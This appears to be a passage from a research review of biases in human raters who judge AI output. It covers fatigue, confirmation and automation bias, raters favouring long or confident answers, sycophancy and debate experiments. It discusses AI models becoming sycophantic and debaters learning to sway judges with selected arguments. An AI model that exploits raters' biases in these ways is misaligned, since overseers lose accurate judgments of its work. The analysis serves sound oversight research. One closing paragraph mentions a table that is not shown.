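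The nurses were specialists guided by software, so less skilled workers might tire differently. An effect of up to 0.10 also remains possible, which could matter if every tired rater erred in the same direction.

### Time and tiredness at Microsoft

Thomas and colleagues studied actual rating work at Microsoft, converting raters' five-point scores for web pages to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were up to 3.8 points below average in the early morning hours and up to 2.7 points above it in the daytime. They also varied by about two points over the week.

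As with the nurses, part of this pattern may come from differences in the items. Microsoft shuffled the pages only among the raters available at the time, and it did not assign raters to random hours. Even so, Thomas and colleagues usually see differences of at most a few points between two versions of a search engine. If raters scored the old version's results at three in the morning and the new version's at noon, the new version could score higher because of when the ratings were made.

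Scores also rose by about one point per hour of continuous work, while they varied less from page to page and raters spent less time on each. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired raters find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check. However, scores tended to go up as people worked longer during the day and down as they worked longer at night, so a single correction for tiredness would be wrong for some raters. The gap between a fairly strict rater and a fairly generous one was much larger, at about 13 points.

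In data from more than 100,000 workers, accuracy on items with known answers was about 0.3% lower for each additional type of task a person did that day. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that switching between tasks caused the drop. Inattentive workers may switch more, and workers struggling with one task may leave it for another.

The study also adds some evidence on anchoring. A rater's second score in a session was more likely than the third to match the first, and the first score's influence faded after about ten scores. Generous raters could explain the correlation in the test by Draws and colleagues, but they don't easily explain this pattern, because generosity wouldn't fade over ten scores.

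### Less care or a different preference?

A tired rater may take less care, which adds random error to the ratings. The rater may also come to prefer a different kind of answer, which adds systematic error if other raters' preferences shift in the same direction.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by one unit of reward. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a rater with a β of 1 picks A about 73% of the time. If tiredness halves β, the figure falls to 62%. A reward model fitted with β fixed at 1 will then estimate the gap as half a unit, but still rank A higher. If tiredness instead left β at 1 but made raters overvalue some feature of B by 1.5 units, they would pick A only 38% of the time, and the reward model would rank B higher.

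The Microsoft scores show that ratings shift, but they don't show that preferences between answers shift too. A rater who marks everything four points lower at night will still rank two answers correctly when both are on the screen. Carelessness does more harm when it leads raters to use a shortcut. If tired raters stop reading and pick the answer with more headings, their choices will show a shared preference for headings.

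Some data workers spend long hours with violent or abusive material, with low pay and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that this strain may change what raters prefer, leading them to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, especially when the user is in distress.

In their simple model, if 20% of ratings come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by three points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the comforting answer an advantage of about 0.12 units in the reward model. The last step of training can magnify this advantage, depending on the penalty that keeps the AI close to its starting version. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the odds of the comforting answer would more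 than triple.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for audits, but they did not measure any rater's state or any change in preferences. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how similar the conditions are for people who compare chatbot answers. Their plan includes tests of finished chatbots, but a chatbot might be comforting because its developer wanted it to be. Distressed raters may also be right about what a distressed user needs.

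Many raters' judgments can shift at once, though. In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally varied by about 0.1 points fell by almost 1.5 points, mainly because of raters in a few countries. The score returned to normal when Microsoft collected new ratings. The drop came just as a major religious festival began, and Thomas and colleagues wonder whether some raters were tired or hungry, but they did not interview the raters.

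A company could give raters the same pairs of answers at random points in their sessions to test whether tiredness makes them less careful or changes their preferences. If tired raters are only less careful, the votes on every pair should move towards an even split. If their preferences have changed, the votes should move towards the same kind of answer across many pairs, including pairs where that kind of answer was already winning.

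## Do prior beliefs and trust in the machine distort oversight?

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes, covers several habits with different replication records. People rate evidence higher when it supports their side, but they seldom refuse to change their minds. Researchers have struggled to reproduce the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the mistaken belief. People who check an AI's work may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In experiments they accept many wrong answers, but the bias is hard to measure because it is often sensible for people to agree with a model that is more accurate than they are.

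### Rating evidence and changing one's mind

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for information, how they weigh it, and whether they update their beliefs. In a debate, a judge who is too strict with opposing arguments may still be persuaded by enough of them, but an honest debater can't win over a judge who refuses to update.

The classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), involved 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. The students then rated the studies from −8 to 8.

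Guess and Coppock based one of the experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018) on the same materials. Their online appendix (2020) includes an exact replication with 118 people. The table shows how many points higher each group rated the study it agreed with.

| Group and question | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters: how well conducted? | 3.1 | 3.2 |
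| Supporters: how convincing? | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents: how well conducted? | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Opponents: how convincing? | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Biased weighing therefore replicated well, though this was one team's replication and not a multi-lab project.

Lord and his coauthors made a second, more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart. Supporters of the death penalty said they had come to favor it more, and opponents said they had come to favor it less. People in the replication said the same. But according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that instead compared people's views before and after they saw the evidence has found polarization on average. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper by Kuhn and Lao, concludes that some people do become more extreme, but not many.

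The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned nearly 700 people to different mixes of evidence. Among those with moderate views, each study in favor of deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against lowered it by about the same amount. People with extreme views also moved towards the evidence, although for them only the effect of the opposing studies was clear. Two more experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, found no backlash either. (*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the article, none of which changes a conclusion.)

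The backfire effect has a similar record. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none. Wood and Porter (2019) tested the idea in five new experiments in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. According to Guess and Coppock, they tried 36 versions of the original design on different issues, and only one backfired. Guess and Coppock also mention an exception that did replicate, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated.

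None of these experiments measured biased search, because the researchers chose what everyone read.

These results are more reassuring for debate than for ordinary ratings. Debate relies on the judge's final verdict, and people do move towards the evidence. But preference comparisons train the reward model on the rating itself, which may not reflect what the rater learned. For example, a rater who opposes the death penalty may learn something from an answer that defends it and still mark that answer down.

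People sometimes have good reason to weigh evidence unevenly. A doctor with good grounds for believing that a drug is dangerous should look harder for flaws in a study that finds it safe. Guess and Coppock point out that even people who reason correctly about probabilities can polarize if they start with different ideas about what the evidence would look like if they were right. So if ratings follow raters' beliefs, we can conclude that the beliefs affect the ratings, but we can't tell whose ratings are wrong.

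### What other people think, and who is speaking

Raters' beliefs can also affect their guesses about other people. In the false consensus effect, people who would make a certain choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who would not. In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues tested this with two imaginary situations, appearing in a supermarket's commercial and contesting a traffic ticket. They found effects (d) of 1.18 and 0.95, among the largest in the project. A d of 1.18 means that about 80% of the time, a random person who would make the choice gives a higher estimate of its popularity than a random person who would not.

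Part of this gap is reasonable, because one's own choice is evidence about other people. Suppose you think every share of people willing to appear in the commercial, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. If you then learn that one randomly chosen person would do it, your best estimate of the share becomes two thirds, and if that person would refuse, it becomes one third. Your own choice can serve as that one piece of evidence, so a gap of 33 percentage points between the estimates of people who would agree and people who would refuse involves no error. People err when they have better information about others and still rely on their own choice.

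Some rating guidelines ask raters to pick the answer that most users would prefer, to reduce the influence of personal taste. The false consensus effect suggests that this instruction will achieve little, because raters will tend to assume that most users share their taste. Showing raters what users chose would give them better evidence of what users prefer.

The source of a statement also affects how people judge it. In Many Labs 1, participants rated a quotation differently depending on whether it was attributed to George Washington or Osama bin Laden (d = 0.32). Klein and colleagues found the effect significant in only about half of the 36 samples and stronger in American ones, plausibly because Washington is more respected in the United States. Similarly, labeling an answer as AI-written could raise scores among raters who admire AI and lower them among raters who distrust it.

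### Checking an AI's suggestions

Companies often speed up labeling by having an AI suggest each label and a person check it. Automation bias would make the checker miss the AI's errors. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine even if it outperforms them, especially after seeing it fail.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest controlled experiments on this kind of work. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that, "according to the AI", came from it. The researchers had actually written the suggestions by hand so they could control the errors. Each person checked ten figures, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

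They varied three features of the task at random:

- **The cost of objecting.** Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people handled the other seven.
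- **Money.** Half of the workers could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. It did not improve accuracy.

The first result shows why counting only the AI errors that people miss is misleading. Making it harder to object led people to miss more errors but did not reduce their overall accuracy. Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed errors depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

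About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favorable view of it accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues conclude that companies should consider attitudes toward AI when choosing reviewers. However, the design favored skeptics because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything would score 43%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same skepticism could easily reduce accuracy.

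The experiment also can't show how many errors people accepted because they trusted the AI, since nobody did the task without suggestions. The errors they missed suggest that knowledge mattered a lot. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that even a careful checker would miss without understanding the labeling rules.

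Even so, suggestions can change the pattern of mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which people made more systematic errors when they corrected a machine's labels than when they worked alone. As with anchoring, agreement among raters would then not prove that their labels were accurate.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied harder questions, on which people had little chance of spotting an error unaided. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, then again after questioning the AI model GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

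People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have done better by copying the model's direct answers, which scored 75%. When the model was wrong, people reached the right answer in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both.

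Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments the model had written for each of the two possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, so they had no significant advantage overall. But they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication.

### When is deferring to the model a mistake?

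Suppose you are right 55% of the time on questions like these, the model is right 75% of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model will be right and you wrong in about 34% of all cases (0.75 × 0.45), and you will be right and the model wrong in about 14% (0.25 × 0.55). The model is therefore right in about 71% of disagreements, so you would do better to switch to its answer unless you have a particular reason not to, such as a contradiction in its output.

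Automation bias means trusting the machine more than its record justifies, or ignoring noticeable signs of an error. Accepting a wrong answer from a better-informed source is no more a bias than following a weather forecast that turns out to be wrong. By this standard, the people in the first study deferred too little.

People who defer to a model selectively can even do better than either they or the model would alone. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people succeeded partly by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy will stop working when models know everything the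 person knows. Recchia and colleagues also describe a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than either alone when the person was better than the AI.

Deferring is much less useful as a method of oversight, because if a rater always accepts the model's answer, the labels copy the model's output, mistakes included, and training on them can't correct those mistakes. A good record on one kind of question is also weak evidence of reliability on another. Recchia and colleagues worry about raters who must decide whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals. A rater impressed by the model's legal knowledge might believe it, although legal knowledge is no evidence of honesty.

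### Twenty minutes of research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The list didn't help, as those who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

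On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the later group, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this rise in confidence as confirmation bias. They suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer.

An unbiased person would sometimes react the same way. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research turns up an apparent error in 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If you find no error, your confidence should rise to about 83%, even though the answer may be wrong. If you find one, it should drop to about 27%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 60%, so an average rise suggests that something went wrong.

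Confirmation bias is one plausible cause. Another is that the model may have made mistakes on the questions where web pages are misleading, in which case even an impartial search would mislead people. An experiment would help separate these explanations if it randomly showed people the right or the wrong answer to the same question before they started their research.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the AI's answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

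### One adviser or two

In a debate, judges see the case for both answers, so they have no single recommendation to defer to. Two experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Each person gave a first answer, exchanged messages over three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers that had access to relevant sources, and answered again.

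In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technical developments. They balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Most participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single adviser.

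| Experiment | Advice | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy in both experiments, while a single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both people with mainstream views and skeptics. The two groups' first answers had been almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62% respectively, so a person's general outlook poorly predicted how accurately they judged a particular claim.

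The results also count against the idea that people refuse to update. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement from a single adviser often led to resistance. Their own figures imply that people changed their answer in about 60% of cases when the adviser disagreed with them, compared with 14% when the adviser agreed. A correct adviser persuaded 75% of the people who had been wrong, and an incorrect adviser persuaded 51% of those who had been right. True claims thus had an advantage, but these judges were too easy to persuade, not too stubborn. (Whether style can win a debate without substance is a separate question.)

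The rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. With two options, people who forgot their first answer and guessed again would have gone from 41% to about 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The evidence is stronger if we include two other groups who read debates and answered again before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which would rarely happen by chance.

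Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. However, accuracy on these questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly different from guessing.

Combining judges' answers improved accuracy more than letting the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues counted the answers as votes, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion between human judges left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62% compared with 63%, unlike the discussions that reduced the conjunction fallacy. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that debate will work equally well with AI judges in place of human ones.

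Both experiments compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time, which Recchia and colleagues consider too easy a test of debate. A real model usually argues for its own best answer. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right about 84% of the time with a correct adviser and 37% with an incorrect one. If they reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 75% of the time, they would score about 72%, slightly above the 70% they scored with debate. On this estimate, debate improves overall accuracy only when the model is right less than about 70% of the time. With a more accurate model, debate would still help in the cases where the model is wrong, because a single adviser then leaves judges right only 37% of the time.

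## Do raters favour answers that are long, confident or flattering?

Across several datasets, crowd workers, experts and ordinary users often pick the longer, more heavily formatted or more confident of two answers. The preference for answers that agree with the user is weaker, and in one recent dataset it almost disappears. Unlike anchoring or framing, these preferences were observed directly in ratings of AI output, so researchers don't have to assume that they carry over to the task. It is harder to tell which of them are errors, because a long answer may win by telling the reader more.

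### Length and formatting

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), when one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 would predict the same rate if being long were worth one unit of reward. Answers with formatting, such as headings or bullet points, had about the same advantage over answers without it.

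Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured many more traits in *Feedback Forensics*. An AI judge decided which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and the researchers checked how often people voted for it. The table uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Each margin is the percentage of comparisons in which users picked the answer with more of the trait, minus the percentage in which they picked the answer with less.

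| Trait | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +17 |
| Wordier | +16 |
| More factually correct | +11 |
| More examples | +10 |
| More confident statements | +10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −5 |
| More avoidant tone | −7 |
| More concise | −9 |

Formatting and length thus predicted votes better than factual correctness did, at least when an AI judged correctness. In MultiPref, the margin for wordier answers was larger, at 37 points among crowd workers and 30 to 32 among experts, so experts favoured length only slightly less.

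Older data show similar patterns. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that clear, distinct sections predicted which answers won in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of crowd workers' choices. In a dataset of Reddit votes, longer and more detailed comments did better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

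All of these results are correlations, and the traits tend to occur together. Long answers usually contain more examples and headings, and none of these studies held answer quality constant.

### When is a longer answer simply better?

*JudgmentBench* used pairs in which one answer was designed to be better. The better answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Raters picked the better answer 66.9% of the time, but we can't tell whether they were responding to its quality or its length. *JudgmentBench* then reversed the lengths and asked returning raters to judge the same pairs again. This didn't isolate length either, because the longer version might contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to reach a word count can change its quality.

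Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to holding content constant. They had an AI rewrite answers to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. The AI then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both versions in a pair were AI rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

On average, people slightly disfavoured the added features (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models favoured them (0.36). So people don't seem to like padding for its own sake, and much of the advantage of long answers in ordinary data probably comes from their additional content. The evidence is limited because some rewrites were obviously clumsy (one answer about exercise mentioned "hemodynamic homeostasis") and most of the questions were a single sentence.

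Lists were an exception. Reward models strongly favored them, and their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of the pairs, so people must have liked the lists too. The preference could easily be real, since a list is quicker to scan than a paragraph.

A reward model can also turn a reasonable preference into a bias. If long answers usually win because they say more, the model may learn to reward length itself, and then give high scores to padding that the raters would have rejected. (Developers can try to correct the reward model for this, with risks of their own.)

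Raters' preferences may also differ from users' for practical reasons. A rater is paid to read both answers, while every extra paragraph takes up a hurried user's time. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that unpaid voters, by contrast, may not read both answers and may go by length, tone or formatting instead. It adds that such votes are difficult to separate from genuine preference.

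In the comparisons of clinical answers examined in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones but tended to score worse on safety, so a preference for thoroughness can't justify the raters' choices.

### Confident answers hide their mistakes

The evidence that confidence misleads raters is stronger, because researchers can count the errors that raters miss. Hosking and colleagues told AI models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller set of answers themselves.

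| Instruction to the AI | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. Quality differed across the three groups, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but these differences cannot explain why the raters' ranking was the reverse of the researchers'. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only 300 answers for each type of error.

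Answers that raters found more assertive also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since a good answer may sound more assured. In Chatbot Arena votes from later years, voters also favoured confident statements and, to a lesser extent, disfavoured admissions of uncertainty.

Raters can reasonably prefer confident answers if the AI sounds confident only when it is likely to be right. Training on their ratings could destroy that connection, because the AI would earn a higher reward for sounding confident whether or not it was likely to be right.

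Raters may be partly influenced by a general impression of an answer when they judge its specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also rated them as less factual, even though an off-topic statement can still be true.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF to look for its source. An AI labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer, holding the other features equal.

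Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to 0.24 units of reward. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so raters did not simply favour flattery over truth.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on who is rating and what the user has said. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to compare how much the winning and losing answers agreed with the user.

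| Dataset | Who chose | Winner agreed more | Winner agreed less | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was the right response. For valid factual claims, the margins were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points.

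When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so they may enjoy hearing that they are right. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and AI models, and some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons.

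Raters may also like a sympathetic tone without wanting agreement on substance. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Someone who writes about a divorce may have good reason to prefer a kind answer.

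In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people picked the flattering version only about half the time, while AI judges picked it 75–85% of the time. This suggests that replacing human raters with AI judges could make sycophancy worse.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters could resist a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and had an AI write two answers to each, one correcting it with an explanation and one endorsing it convincingly. Raters, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The experiment shows that raters can be fooled, but it doesn't show that they like to be agreed with, because they were not the users who held the misconception.

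### Do ratings make chatbots sycophantic?

Even if raters favor agreement, sycophancy could have other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then learned to imitate example answers, and were finally trained on preferences. Each model took three tests of sycophancy, which gave nine comparisons.

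The models already showed at least 92% of their post-training sycophancy before preference training began. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, though some forms then increased.

This does not completely rule out the raters' influence. Larger AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so raters' preferences could have reached the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues had no way to trace this.

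A model can learn to agree with users from comparisons that don't favor agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), other AI models generated both the winning and the losing answers, and about 6% of each group agreed with the user. The trained model still became more likely to agree. So checking whether raters reward agreement isn't enough to predict whether a model will become sycophantic.

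### Do repeated claims seem truer to raters?

People tend to judge a claim as truer if they have seen it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported this illusory truth effect in 1977, and it has held up much better than social priming. In 2021, Henderson, Simons and Barr published a replication whose plan a journal had accepted in advance. The 567 people in their analysis gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 out of 7, compared with 4.14 for new ones. The effect shrank as the delay before repetition grew from minutes to a month, but it did not disappear.

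The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for truth. If so, smooth and well-organized prose might seem truer too, which would link the effect to raters' preference for polished answers. This link is a guess, because none of the rating studies above varied how often raters had seen a claim.

Familiarity may have little effect in many preference comparisons, because two answers to the same question often make the same claims and would both benefit. Repetition within an answer is also easy to notice, and Hosking and colleagues found that it lowered scores. Familiarity seems more likely to matter when a rater sees the same false claim in dozens of answers over several weeks. To test this, researchers could show raters randomly chosen claims a week before the raters score answers that contain them.

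### Sixty-eight debates about detective stories

Debate should protect a judge from confident falsehoods, because an opponent can point them out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style could still sway the verdict. They used four detective puzzles with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of the original puzzle had most often suspected. Each side spoke three times. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

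Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which the researchers had an AI rewrite the later speeches of one side. There were four manipulations:

- **Anchoring.** The debater kept returning to a fact from its opening speech.
- **Fallacies.** The debater used faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's argument.
- **Jargon.** The debater described ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
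- **Verbosity.** The debater gave a longer argument with a second reason for the accusation.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and paid them a bonus for naming the culprit. They excluded 31, nearly all for reading too fast, although their preregistered plan did not include this exclusion rule. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate.

Overall, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when its speeches were manipulated and 49.7% of the time when the other side's were, and the 8.6 points are half of that difference.

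| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only 72 to 76 people judged each type of manipulation, so no single type showed a significant effect, and we can't tell from this experiment which ones work. Two of the labels are also misleading. The "anchoring" manipulation involved no number, so it didn't test the anchoring effect that replicates so well. The "verbosity" manipulation gave judges an additional relevant reason, and it isn't a mistake to find two reasons more convincing than one.

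The main problem with the 8.6-point figure is how Liu and colleagues chose the debates. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model favoured the manipulated side more than it had in the ordinary debate, and none favoured it less. Otherwise they generated a new version and tried again.

If people and AI models find similar arguments persuasive, this screening makes the estimate larger than the effect of a typical manipulated debate. It also makes the cause less certain. Even if jargon had no effect, some rewrites might argue the case better than others. The screening would tend to select those rewrites, and human judges would then move towards the manipulated side because it was better argued. A fairer comparison would put plain rewrites through the same screening.

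However, the screening resembles what training might do, since a debater rewarded for winning will also keep the arguments that sway its judge. Training could search far more arguments than Liu and colleagues did, and might find more effective ones. The 8.6 points are therefore more useful as evidence that selected arguments can sway judges than as a measure of how much any named bias does.

In the ordinary debates, judges chose side A 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when A's speeches were manipulated, so all of the apparent effect came from debates in which B's speeches were manipulated. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this pattern may be due to chance, but it doesn't fit the assumption that a manipulation helps both sides equally.

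Judges were also poor at finding the culprit in these stories, even without manipulation. The published figures imply that they were right about 51% of the time in the ordinary debates and 52% in the manipulated ones, hardly better than chance.

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But each story was run in only one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories where the accuser spoke first may have been easier. The researchers would need to run each story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

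Only 30% of the people who judged manipulated debates correctly identified the manipulated side afterwards. Those who did had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but Liu and colleagues asked about it only after the verdict, when people may have been more willing to find fault with the side they had just rejected.

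## What happens to training when the assumed bias is wrong?

A developer can ignore a bias that raters have, or correct for one that they don't. Either mistake can make a reward model rank the worse answer higher, and the developer can't tell from the votes alone which mistake it was. Even when the bias is real, the developer can overcorrect by relying on an original study that overestimated its size.

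### A pull that more data cannot remove

The Boltzmann-rational model has no term for an error that raters share, but it is easy to add one:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(Δr + b))

Here Δr is A's true advantage in reward, r(A) − r(B), and b is the raters' systematic bias towards A, in the same units. If raters like headings for their own sake and only A has them, b is positive. If b is zero, the formula reduces to the standard one.

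Suppose A is worse than B by half a unit (Δr = −0.5), b is 1 and β is 1. The sum of Δr and b is 0.5, so 62% of raters pick A, the worse answer. Asking more raters only makes it more certain that A will win. Changing β doesn't help either, because A wins at any positive β whenever Δr + b is above zero. With β at 5, 92% of raters pick A, and with β at 0.1, 51% do.

If raters have no shared bias but are very unreliable (b = 0, β = 0.3), about 46% pick A, so each rater does only slightly better than chance. But the majority of 100 such raters picks the better answer about 74% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 about 99% of the time.

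In all four rows of the table, β is 1 and 62% of raters vote for A. A developer who knew that the bias b was 1 could subtract it and recover the right ranking. But 62% of raters would also vote for A if nobody had a bias and A were better by half a unit.

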